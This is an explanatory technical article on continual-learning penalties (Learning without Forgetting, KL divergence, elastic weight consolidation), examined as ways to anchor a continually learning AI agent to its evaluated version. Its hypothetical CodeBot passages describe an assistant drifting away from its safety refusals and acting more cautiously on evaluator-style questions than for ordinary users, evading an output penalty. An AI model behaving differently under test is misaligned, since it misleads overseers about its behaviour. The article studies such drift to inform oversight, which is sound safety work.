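# Output and weight penalties from continual learning as precedents for anchoring a learning agent to a reference model

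## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what does it mean to anchor a model to a reference?

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities in a neural network after training on something new. It is the main obstacle to continual learning, which means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data streams without free access to the earlier data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry tend to work around the problem by retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new, despite the computation this requires. That is hardly practical for a system that has to learn from each day's use.

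Researchers have looked for remedies that need fewer resources since the late 1980s. Two families of methods record the state of the earlier model and penalize the new one for moving away from it, either in its outputs or in its weights. Some proposals for keeping an AI agent's values stable while it keeps learning after release use the same approach, so results from the older methods may offer evidence about how well these proposals would work.

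A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly computes a loss (a score of how wrong the outputs are on the current examples) and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If a network that has learned task A is then trained only on task B, the loss doesn't measure performance on A, so training will change a weight that A depends on if the change helps with B.

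A model with only two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Task A asks for the output 1 on the input (1, 1). Gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. Task B asks for the output 0 on the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training on B lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The model now gets B right, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Setting w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would solve both tasks, and training on A and B in alternation finds those values. Larger networks behave similarly. As van de Ven and colleagues stress, a network that forgets its first task under sequential training can learn both when the examples are interleaved, so a lack of capacity is not the cause.

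Freezing a model's weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also stop the model from learning. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma, where stability means retaining what was learned before and plasticity means being able to learn new things. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) lists what can happen when a model that has learned some tasks starts on another. It may learn the new task at the expense of the old ones, keep the old ones and fail at the new one, manage both, or manage neither. A low forgetting score means little without a matching score for new learning, because a model that never updates also forgets nothing.

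### From addition facts to pseudorehearsal

Connectionists, who built the neural networks of the 1980s, expected new learning to disturb old learning somewhat. Hinton and colleagues thought in 1986 that the disturbance might be mild, because the many small weight changes for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. In McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 experiments, the disturbance was severe. They trained a standard network on the seventeen "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got every one right, and then trained it on the seventeen "twos" sums alone. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the field's first decade, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos. Five trials later they were down to 1%, and by fifteen trials the network got none right.

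By contrast, Barnes and Underwood showed in 1959 that people who learn to pair nonsense syllables with one set of adjectives, and then with a second set, lose the first pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of the same test, it again forgot abruptly. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found that a range of similar models rapidly forgot well-learned items, and that further learning did not reliably make the models better at telling studied items from new ones.

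How much a network has forgotten depends on how forgetting is measured. Hetherington and Seidenberg timed how long networks took to relearn old material, and found that networks that failed every recall test often relearned it very quickly. French adds that later work showed not all forgetting is so easily reversed. When a model fails a test of a safety behaviour it had previously learned, traces of that training may remain in its weights, but they don't make the model any safer to use.

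French also describes "weight cliffs", regions where a small step in the weights wrecks earlier learning. His evidence is indirect because it concerns learning speed, not retention. Kolen and Pollack showed that tiny changes in a very small network's starting weights greatly alter how long it takes to learn one logical function. If weight cliffs do exist, holding weights close to their old values may not preserve behaviour. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared in networks that had first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain. Language models also train on vast amounts of text before any new task, so the addition-facts numbers may not apply to them.

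The most straightforward remedy was rehearsal, now usually called replay, which mixes some of the old examples into the new training. Every variant that researchers tried reduced forgetting, but all of them need the old examples. In 1995 Robins introduced pseudorehearsal, which does not. Before the new training starts, the trainer feeds the network random inputs and records its outputs. Each input and its recorded output make a "pseudopattern", and the trainer mixes these pseudopatterns with the examples of the new task. The pseudopatterns approximately record the function that the network computed before the new training, even if they contain nothing true about the world. Pseudorehearsal cut forgetting significantly, though it did not work as well as rehearsing the original examples. French listed as an open question how to choose inputs that better capture what the network had learned.

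Interest revived in 2013, when two groups showed that modern deep networks also forget catastrophically. Researchers still use Robins's basic arrangement, in which the old network supplies targets for the new one.

### Measuring the distance from a reference model

In current terms Robins's old network is a reference model, a frozen earlier model from which training penalizes departures. Reference anchoring means adding that penalty to the training objective:

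total loss = loss on the new task + λ × distance from the reference model

The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes distance from the reference. An output penalty measures this distance by comparing the two models' outputs on a chosen set of inputs, called the anchor inputs. Learning without Forgetting is the best-known method of this kind. A weight penalty measures how far the parameters have moved from their earlier values. Elastic weight consolidation does this, with a larger penalty for moving weights that mattered more to the old task.

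The two-weight model shows how differently output and weight penalties can act. Suppose training on B includes an output penalty equal to the squared change in the answer to A's input. Training then ends at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which is right on both tasks. If we instead use a plain weight penalty, the squared movement of each weight from 0.5, with λ = 1, training ends at w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 0.5, which is off by 0.25 on each task. The example favors the output penalty because its single anchor input is the whole of task A.

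When a model's outputs are probabilities, the usual measure of difference is the KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same possible outputs,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) between two distributions p and q is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the log ratio of each output's probability under p to its probability under q. It is zero when the distributions match, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Swapping p and q generally changes its value.

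Suppose that on some request the reference model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, while the learning model has drifted to 0.99 and 0.01. With the reference first, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), about 1.61 nats. With the learning model first, it is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), about 0.64 nats. If instead the reference gives the first answer with probability 0.99 and the learning model has drifted to an even split, the divergence is about 0.64 nats with the reference first and 1.61 with the learning model first.

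*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) follows the convention that KL is forward when the reference comes first and reverse when the learning model does. Forward KL heavily penalizes a learning model for dropping something the reference does, and the penalty grows without limit as the model's probability of the dropped answer nears zero. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a model for doing something the reference almost never does, but penalizes omissions only lightly. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, overstates this when it describes the learner as collapsing onto a single kind of output "without penalty" under reverse KL. There is a penalty, but it is capped. The dropped answer's own term is zero, but its probability has to move to other answers, and in the first case above a total collapse would give a penalty of ln 2, about 0.69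 nats.

For forgetting, how strongly each direction of KL pushes the learner back during training may matter more than the size of the penalty. We can apply the gradients in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* to the first case, where the learner's probability for the second answer has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. Forward KL pushes that answer's raw score back up with a strength of 0.49, the difference between the two probabilities. Reverse KL weights its push by the learner's own probability for the answer, which reduces the strength to about 0.05. If the probability falls to 1 in 10,000, the forward push stays near 0.5 but the reverse push drops to about 0.001, so reverse KL does very little to bring back a behaviour that has almost gone.

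Developers nonetheless commonly use reverse KL to anchor language models during reinforcement learning. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, define it token by token against a frozen reference model, called a reference policy in reinforcement learning. They give the usual reasons for including it: it steadies the updates, limits drift from the earlier supervised model and preserves general capabilities.

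KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of outputs, not on their consequences, so a small divergence can hide a change that matters a great deal. If a model's chance of taking a harmful action on a given request rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the forward KL is about 0.01 nats and the reverse about 0.04. A shift from an even split between two harmless phrasings to a 70/30 split produces a larger divergence, more than 0.08 nats in either direction.

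### The anchoring proposal

In the proposal under examination, an agent keeps updating its weights after release. Its developer stores a frozen copy of the version that evaluators tested and penalizes departures from that copy in every later update.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) comes close to this. The essay explains that developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, so the model they tested is the one in use. Continual learning removes the freeze. In January 2026 the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, but saw strong commercial pressure toward it. One possible response it lists is "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state and trigger automatic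 re-evaluation if it strays too far. A drift bound triggers this check only after the model has drifted, whereas a penalty discourages drift while the model is learning. Both need a measure of distance, which the essay does not specify.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things, adjusts the same weights that later updates will adjust again, so a model that can forget old skills can also forget the values it learned in safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this can happen without offering experimental evidence, but it follows directly from how gradient training works.

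The essay's running example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users push back when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them turn out to have legitimate reasons. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns that pushback usually means a legitimate user, and it refuses less and less. This differs from the loss of the addition facts, which was a side effect of learning something else, because CodeBot's new data directly reward the change that evaluators would object to. A penalty for moving away from the tested version would therefore oppose the learning signal, and the value of λ would determine which had the stronger effect. CodeBot's data stream also lacks marked boundaries between tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues note that some continual-learning methods rely on such boundaries, for instance to decide when to replace the stored copy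 of the model.

The older experiments also measured something narrower than what the proposal is meant to achieve. Continual-learning studies mostly report task accuracy, the share of correct answers on a test set. Observable behaviour is much broader and covers everything the model outputs on any input, including its refusals and its particular mistakes. Two image classifiers can both score 90% and still disagree on a fifth of the images. Values are broader still, and harder to observe. They are the aims and priorities that govern an agent's choices in both tested and untested situations, and people can currently only infer them, mostly from behaviour.

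CodeBot can illustrate how these differ. Suppose it learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and becomes more cautious when answering them than when answering ordinary users. Its behaviour under test could match the vetted version's exactly, so an output penalty would miss the selective caution if the anchor inputs resembled test questions. Or suppose it learns a programming library that came out after its release. It will then answer some questions quite differently from the frozen copy, and an output penalty would penalise those differences even though CodeBot's values have not changed.

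## How does penalizing changes in a model's outputs work?

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) adds new categories to an image classifier without using the images it originally learned from, because those images may be proprietary, may be too cumbersome to train on again, or may not have been kept. The method uses the new task's images both as examples of the new categories and as anchor inputs.

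### The procedure

Suppose a network can sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object and must now learn to tell bird species apart. Its earlier layers turn an image into a set of features, and both tasks share those layers. Each task has its own output layer, which turns the features into probabilities.

The trainer first runs every bird photograph through the old network and records the probabilities it gives to the 1,000 original categories. These probabilities don't have to be correct or even sensible, because they are only a record of what the old network does. Robins's pseudopatterns worked the same way, except that he used random inputs, while Li and Hoiem use real photographs.

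The trainer then adds an output unit for each bird species, with random starting weights. During a warm-up stage only these new units learn, and the rest of the network stays frozen. Random units make large errors at first, and without the warm-up those errors would also change the shared layers. Once the new units have settled, the trainer unfreezes the whole network and minimizes

total loss = loss on the bird labels + λ × distillation loss + weight decay

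Weight decay is a routine small penalty on large weights. Li and Hoiem set λ to 1 in most of their experiments.

### The distillation loss

Distillation means training one model to match the output probabilities of another. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress large models into small ones. They observed that even the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. A network that is almost certain an image shows a 2 might give 3 a chance of one in a million and 7 a chance of one in a billion, which means that this particular 2 looks more like a 3. Such small numbers barely affect an ordinary loss, so Hinton and colleagues soften the probabilities before comparing them. Softening with a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

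pᵢ′ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Li and Hoiem use T = 2, which amounts to taking square roots. The one-in-a-million chance becomes about one in a thousand. If p′ stands for the softened recorded probabilities and q′ for the softened probabilities of the learning model, the distillation loss on one image is

−Σ pᵢ′ ln qᵢ′ = Σ pᵢ′ ln(pᵢ′ / qᵢ′) − Σ pᵢ′ ln pᵢ′ = KL(p′‖q′) + constant

The constant is the entropy of the recorded probabilities, which training can't change because they were recorded beforehand. Minimizing the distillation loss is therefore the same as minimizing the forward KL divergence, with the reference model as the first argument.

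For example, suppose the old network gave two categories probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the softened probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If the learning model now gives 0.5 to each category, softening leaves its probabilities unchanged. The loss is then about 0.69 nats, of which 0.56 is the constant and 0.13 is the KL divergence. Without softening, the KL divergence would be 0.37 nats.

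Softening reduced the penalty in that example, but it increases the penalty on changes in rare outputs. Without softening, a rise in a harmful action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 receives a smaller penalty than a harmless shift in phrasing from 50/50 to 70/30. At T = 2 the order reverses, with a forward KL of about 0.06 nats for the harmful change and 0.02 for the harmless one. This might suit a developer who worries about rare actions, but Hinton and colleagues point out that ordinary training hardly constrains a model's scores for very unlikely answers. Those scores may therefore be mostly noise, and a high temperature makes the learning model copy them more closely.

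Temperature also changes how strongly the penalty pulls on the model. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the pull on the first category's raw score falls from 0.4 without softening to 0.125 at T = 2. Hinton and colleagues compensate by multiplying the softened loss by T², but Li and Hoiem's formula omits this factor. A λ that works at one temperature may therefore be too weak or too strong at another.

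Li and Hoiem tried three other ways of measuring the difference in outputs, including the plain squared difference. The distillation loss did slightly better than the rest, but they concluded that the choice of measure is not crucial. Their tests don't show whether this holds for rare outputs, because those hardly affect average accuracy.

### What Li and Hoiem's experiments found

Li and Hoiem ran most of their experiments on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. They started with copies trained on either ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 object categories) or Places365 (about 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene). They then trained the network on a much smaller task, which was recognizing everyday objects from the PASCAL VOC dataset, bird species, or indoor scenes, each with 5,000 to 6,000 training images. They also tried handwritten digits, where they expected the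 method to do badly because digits look nothing like photographs of objects.

The table compares the method with fine-tuning, which trains on the new task at a low learning rate without a penalty, and with joint training, which mixes in the old images and their labels. It shows how many percentage points of old-task accuracy each method lost, averaged over three runs. The starting accuracy was about 57% on ImageNet and 52% on Places365.

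| Old task → new task | Fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → VOC objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet → scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet → birds | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Places365 → VOC objects | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Places365 → scenes | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Places365 → birds | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet → digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

On the six pairs that involve only photographs, the penalty prevented more than half of the forgetting that fine-tuning caused. It also reduced plasticity only slightly. New-task accuracy was higher than with fine-tuning on four of the seven pairs, which Li and Hoiem hadn't expected. The largest shortfall was one point, on the Places365-to-birds pair. Freezing the shared layers would have protected Places365 completely, but the network would have reached only 22.5% on birds, compared with 34.8% under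 Learning without Forgetting.

The digits experiment failed, as Li and Hoiem had predicted. Joint training lost almost nothing on ImageNet, so a single network could handle both tasks. But the penalty held the old outputs steady only on pictures of digits, which did little to preserve the network's answers on photographs.

The penalty worked less well on VGG, a larger network than AlexNet. After learning to classify birds, VGG lost 18.1 points on ImageNet with fine-tuning, 8.2 with the penalty and 0.2 with joint training. The penalty still prevented more than half of the forgetting, but AlexNet lost only 2.3 points with it. In all these experiments, Li and Hoiem chose how long to train by looking only at new-task accuracy, so a developer who cared more about the old task could probably have kept more of its accuracy.

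Learning without Forgetting also tests simpler ways of limiting change, such as cutting the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth. After training on bird classification, a network with this lower rate had an ImageNet accuracy of 52.2%, compared with 54.7% for one trained with the paper's output penalty. It was also less accurate on the birds. Updating an agent in small steps may therefore not be enough to protect what it already knows.

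Another alternative was a plain weight penalty, ½λ‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ holds the shared weights' original values. Li and Hoiem tried it at several strengths on two task pairs. Its results fell between those of fine-tuning and freezing the shared layers, and the output penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy on the old and new tasks. They suggest that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs. However, their weight penalty treated every weight as equally important, so the comparison is weak evidence about elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights more.

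When Li and Hoiem added several tasks in sequence, they recomputed the recorded outputs for all earlier tasks before each new one, so the reference moved with the model. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in one round, the penalty in the next round anchors it to 0.8. As tasks accumulated, accuracy on old tasks fell more slowly than with fine-tuning but dropped below that of joint training.

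In one small experiment, Li and Hoiem applied the method to a video tracker that keeps learning while it follows an object. Because the frames arrive during training, they could not record the old network's outputs in advance. Instead, they kept a fixed copy of the original network and ran the training data through both the copy and the learning network, which is essentially how the anchoring proposal would work. The tracking score rose from 0.373 to 0.383, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment measured only how well the tracker followed new objects and did not test retention.

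### Does the penalty need old data?

In *Active Long Term Memory Networks*, Furlanello, Zhao and colleagues (2016) independently developed a nearly identical method but were less optimistic about doing without old images. Their network first learned to recognise toy vehicles and to identify which of 88 camera positions each picture was taken from, which it did correctly 91% of the time. The network then learned ImageNet, with a penalty on the squared difference between its old and new outputs for the toy-vehicle tasks.

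Without a penalty, accuracy on camera positions fell to 3%. It ended at 57% with a penalty computed only on ImageNet pictures, and at 90% when Furlanello and colleagues also computed the penalty on old toy-vehicle pictures. Adding the old pictures barely changed ImageNet accuracy (41% rather than 40%). Furlanello and colleagues concluded that a network needs old inputs, either stored or generated, to fully maintain performance on the original task, but they also called their results without old images encouraging. Li and Hoiem slightly overstate this conclusion as a claim that old data are necessary to maintain performance.

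Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started with a very large dataset and added a small one, whereas Furlanello and colleagues started with a narrow, highly controlled dataset and then trained for ten passes over more than a million varied photographs. Li and Hoiem also attribute part of the difference to their warm-up stage, but their own tests suggest that this part was small. Omitting the warm-up lowered old-task accuracy by four to eight points with fine-tuning but by about one point at most with Learning without Forgetting, which is far too little to explain a fall from 91% to 57%.

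The two versions of Furlanello and colleagues' method differed only in their anchor inputs, so the gap between 57% and 90% is good evidence that the choice of inputs matters a great deal. The better version didn't use the old labels, because the old network supplied the targets. Li and Hoiem assumed that the old images were unavailable, but the developer of a deployed agent could keep prompts from the agent's safety training and use them as anchor inputs.

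Even with old images, accuracy dropped during the first passes over the new data before it recovered. The learning model starts as an exact copy of the reference, so the penalty is zero at first and only resists change after the outputs have moved. An agent that serves users while it trains could therefore behave worse for a while, even if the penalty eventually restored its old behaviour.

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation*, tested Learning without Forgetting under much easier conditions. They split an image dataset at random into four parts and trained a network on one part after another, so the new images always resembled the old ones. They then froze the network's features and used all the data to train a simple classifier on them. For comparison, they saved a copy of an unpenalized network after each part and combined the features of all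 the copies, which gave them a system that can't forget anything it has learned.

Learning without Forgetting roughly matched the combined copies, so in this setting it prevented nearly all the harm from forgetting. Joint training, which uses all the data seen so far, still produced better features. Hess and colleagues argue that a network can discover some patterns only when it sees the relevant examples together. Some of joint training's lead over output penalties may therefore come from better learning rather than less forgetting. However, their test measures feature quality, and a network's answers can change even if its features stay good.

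### Later output penalties

Most later methods changed the anchor inputs or when the trainer records the old outputs. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) designed *iCaRL* for a classifier that receives new classes in batches and must always choose among all the classes so far. The trainer keeps a limited number of old images. Before each update, the current network scores the new and stored images for every old class, and training then penalizes changes in those scores. As *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) notes, iCaRL doesn't soften the old model's probabilities. It classifies an image by comparing the image's features with the average features of each class's stored examples.

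Rebuffi and colleagues tested iCaRL's components separately on a dataset of 100 classes. When the classes arrived ten at a time, distillation on new images alone gave an average accuracy of 44.4%. Adding 2,000 stored images raised this to 59.3%, and classifying by average features raised it to 64.1%. But when the classes arrived two at a time and the network's own outputs determined the class, adding distillation to a version with stored images lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 36.6%. One likely reason is that iCaRL's targets for the old classes come from the previous network rather than the true labels, so mistakes can carry over through dozens of updates.

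Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues (2017), in *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning*, avoided storing old images by protecting part of the network's internal features. After each task, they train a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. Here the input is the classifier's features, and the code has to retain what the old task needs. When the next task arrives, the trainer adds a second penalty to that of Learning without Forgetting:

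(α/2) × ‖code of the new features − code of the old features‖²

Features that don't affect the autoencoder's code can change freely. The autoencoder takes up about 3 megabytes, compared with 250 for the classifier. Across three new tasks, the extra penalty reduced the average drop in ImageNet accuracy from 1.9 points to 1.0, but lowered accuracy on the new tasks by 0.2 points. The method still computes both penalties on the new task's images. Rannen Triki and colleagues suggest that when these images represent the old ones poorly, generating data similar to the old images with autoencoders would work better.

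Dark Experience Replay needs no boundaries between tasks. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) save a random sample of the inputs the network sees during training, along with the logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) it produces for them at the time. They use reservoir sampling, which gives every input in the stream the same chance of ending up in the store, even if the stream's length isn't known in advance. Training then penalizes the squared difference between the stored and current logits. Hinton and colleagues had shown that distillation at a very high temperature reduces to matching logits in this way.

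A system like CodeBot, whose data arrive in one continuous stream, could use Dark Experience Replay without deciding when one task ends and another begins. However, the stored logits come from many moments in training, so there is no single reference model. If CodeBot had already become less cautious, its less cautious answers would gradually fill the store, and the penalty would help preserve them. To anchor an agent to a vetted version, a developer would have to take the stored outputs from that version only. Buzzega and colleagues recognised a related problem: a sudden shift in the data can leave badly biased logits in the store. Their extended method, Dark Experience Replay++, also trains on the true labels of the stored examples, but many of an agent's choices have no such labels.

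Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording took a more theoretical approach to output penalties, treating a network as a function and measuring how much that function changes. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018), they trained the same network from three random starting points on 5,000 images. The three sets of weights began far apart and moved further apart, but the networks' outputs began almost the same and diverged only late in training. Very different weights can therefore compute nearly the same function, so a large change in the weights does not necessarily mean a large change in behaviour. According to Buzzega and colleagues, the resulting continual-learning method stores past examples with the network's outputs at the end of each task, and penalizes later differences from those outputs. Benjamin and colleagues tested the method for continual learning in only one experiment,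 on handwritten digits.

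## How does penalizing changes in a model's weights work?

Networks with very different weights can behave alike, so a useful weight penalty has to reflect how much the old behaviour depends on each weight. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which estimates this dependence. EWC adds a penalty that grows as each weight moves away from its old value, and grows faster for weights that the old task relies on more. They expect this to leave room for learning because a large network can perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so some good solution to the new task probably lies close to the old one.

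### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Bayes' rule combines a prior, the probability of the weights before seeing some data, with the data to give a posterior, their probability afterwards. For a network that learns task A and then task B, it gives

ln p(w | A, B) = ln p(B | w) + ln p(w | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on B with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior after A, which acts as the prior for B. It contains all the information about the weights in A's data, so a learner that could store it exactly would no longer need that data.

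The exact probability distribution over the weights given task A's data is impossible to store for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the weights at the end of training on A. The loss on A is at a minimum there and its slope is zero, so its curvature determines how fast it rises nearby. If the loss curves steeply along some weight, A's data determine that weight's value precisely and the Gaussian is narrow along it. The Gaussian's precision, which is one divided by its variance, equals this curvature.

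To estimate the curvature, EWC uses the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output distribution responds to a small change in a weight:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ ln p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²

The average runs over the old task's inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model's own probabilities. The full Fisher matrix also has an entry for every pair of weights, which would mean a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, with one value per weight. If aᵢ is the value of weight i after training on A, the objective becomes

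total loss = loss on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Huszár (2017) explains in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that, in a strict derivation, λ would be the number of training examples in A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues made λ adjustable. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) compares the penalty's effect to weight decay that pulls each weight toward its old value instead of toward zero.

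For example, suppose two weights are both 0 after task A and have Fisher values of 10 and 0.1. The loss on task B is ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)², which pulls both toward 1. With λ = 1, each weight settles at 1/(1 + Fᵢ), so the important weight settles at 0.09 and the unimportant one at 0.91. With a uniform penalty of the same average strength, 5.05, both settle at 0.17.

The uniform penalty does worse on both tasks. The loss on B is 0.70 with the uniform penalty and 0.42 with EWC. The estimated rise in the loss on A, ½ Σ Fᵢwᵢ², is 0.14 with the uniform penalty and 0.08 with EWC. The uniform penalty holds the second weight firmly, although the loss on A hardly depends on it, and lets the first weight move too far.

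### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They made each new task by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same random way. The tasks are equally hard for a network that connects every pixel to every unit, but each requires a different solution. With plain training, the error on the first task rose steeply as soon as training on the second began. A uniform penalty protected the first task much better, but the network could not learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and retained the first.

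They also compared EWC with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training, on a longer sequence of tasks. The setup favored dropout because the trainer could choose when to stop by checking the error on every task so far. Dropout's performance still got worse as tasks accumulated, while EWC's error rate grew only modestly.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues then found that when the rearrangement covered almost the whole image, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but shared weights in the layers closest to the output. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found that forgetting in image classifiers comes mainly from those later layers, and that EWC works mainly by keeping them stable. They also warned that methods developed on rearranged digits may work only in limited settings.

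The second set of experiments used Atari video games. Each agent trained on ten games, drawn at random from a pool of 19 in which a standard agent can reach human level. It played one game at a time and returned to the same games several times. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1 and the agent never learned to play more than one game. Agents with EWC learned to play several, although they scored lower than ten separate networks would have.

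The agents also had a store of recent experience for each game, which they replayed when training on that game, a module that recognised which game they were playing, and a small number of parameters specific to each game. The plain agents' low scores still show that something had to protect the shared weights between sessions. But the penalty did not have to preserve skill at a game indefinitely without further practice, as it would for a safety behaviour that later updates never train again.

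### The link to output penalties

For small changes, EWC's penalty also approximates an output penalty. Let δᵢ be the change in weight i, and consider the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the old task's inputs. It is zero when δ is zero. To first order it stays zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and their small changes cancel in the average. The second-order term is what remains:

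KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

Forward and reverse KL share this term, so the choice between them makes no difference for small changes. If we drop the terms for pairs of different weights, the right-hand side is EWC's penalty with λ = 1.

EWC therefore approximates an output penalty whose anchor inputs are the old task's data, even after the trainer has deleted those data. Learning without Forgetting compares outputs directly, but only on the new task's inputs. The developer of a deployed agent could calculate the Fisher values once, on prompts from the agent's safety training, and store them with the vetted weights. Later updates would not need the prompts. They would also take less computation than updates with an output penalty, which requires running the old network on every new example, as *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) points out.

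### Where the approximation breaks

The formula describes how the outputs respond to very small weight changes, and can be badly wrong for larger ones. Suppose a model has one weight, the log-odds that it refuses some harmful request. If p is the probability of refusal, the Fisher information is p(1 − p). If the vetted model refuses 99% of the time and later training reduces this to 50%, the true forward KL is 0.64 nats, but the approximation gives only 0.10. If the vetted model instead refused 99.99% of the time, the true figure would be 0.69 and the approximation 0.004.

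This happens because a very confident model barely responds to a small change in the weight, so the Fisher value at that point is tiny, even though a large enough change would still remove the behaviour. In this example, the more reliably the vetted model refuses, the less the penalty protects that behaviour. The approximation can also overestimate the divergence. If the vetted model refuses half the time and the rate drifts to 99%, the true forward KL is 1.61 nats and the approximation gives 2.64.

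Keeping only the diagonal causes a different error. In the earlier two-weight model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the answer to task A stays the same if one weight falls and the other rises by an equal amount. The full Fisher matrix gives a penalty proportional to (δ₁ + δ₂)², the squared change in the answer, so training can reach the weights that solve both tasks. The diagonal gives δ₁² + δ₂², which is the plain weight penalty that left an error of 0.25 on each task.

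The diagonal is too strict there, but a Fisher estimate can also be too permissive. To check their estimate, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single Atari game and added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less damage than the same amount spread evenly, so the estimate does identify important weights to some extent. They then added noise only in directions where, according to the estimate, the output would not change at all. Yet this noise did as much damage as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights.

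They concluded that the method is overconfident about which parameters are unimportant. The test doesn't separate the possible causes, which include the size of the noise and errors in the estimate. A weight penalty on an anchored agent could therefore stay near zero while the agent's behaviour deteriorates, so a developer could not use a low penalty as evidence that the agent still behaves like the vetted version.

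### Shortcuts in estimating the Fisher information

The original paper did not explain in detail how to compute the Fisher values, and later researchers have done it in several ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five of them. The exact calculation requires a separate gradient for every possible class of every old image. The empirical Fisher takes less computation because it uses only the gradient for the correct class.

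Some popular software libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch of images before squaring them, so gradients of opposite sign can cancel. If two images give a weight gradients of +1 and −1, the average of the squared gradients is 1, but the square of their sum is 0. Van de Ven thinks this batched version is probably the most widely used in continual-learning research.

He tested all five on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, which he split into five tasks of two classes each. The network had a separate output layer for each task. The accuracies below are averages over 30 runs, using the value of λ that worked best for each method.

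| How the Fisher values were computed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every class, all old images | 84.9% |
| Every class, 500 old images | 84.6% |
| One class per image, drawn from the model's probabilities | 83.8% |
| Correct class only (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% |
| Correct class only, gradients summed over batches of 128 | 83.4% |
| No penalty | 69.5% |

Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, on fewer images if necessary. The exact method beat the empirical Fisher by only about 1.6 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.7 on each method's score. All five methods beat training without a penalty by about 14 points or more. On a similar test with handwritten digits, they all reached about 99%, compared with 85% without a penalty.

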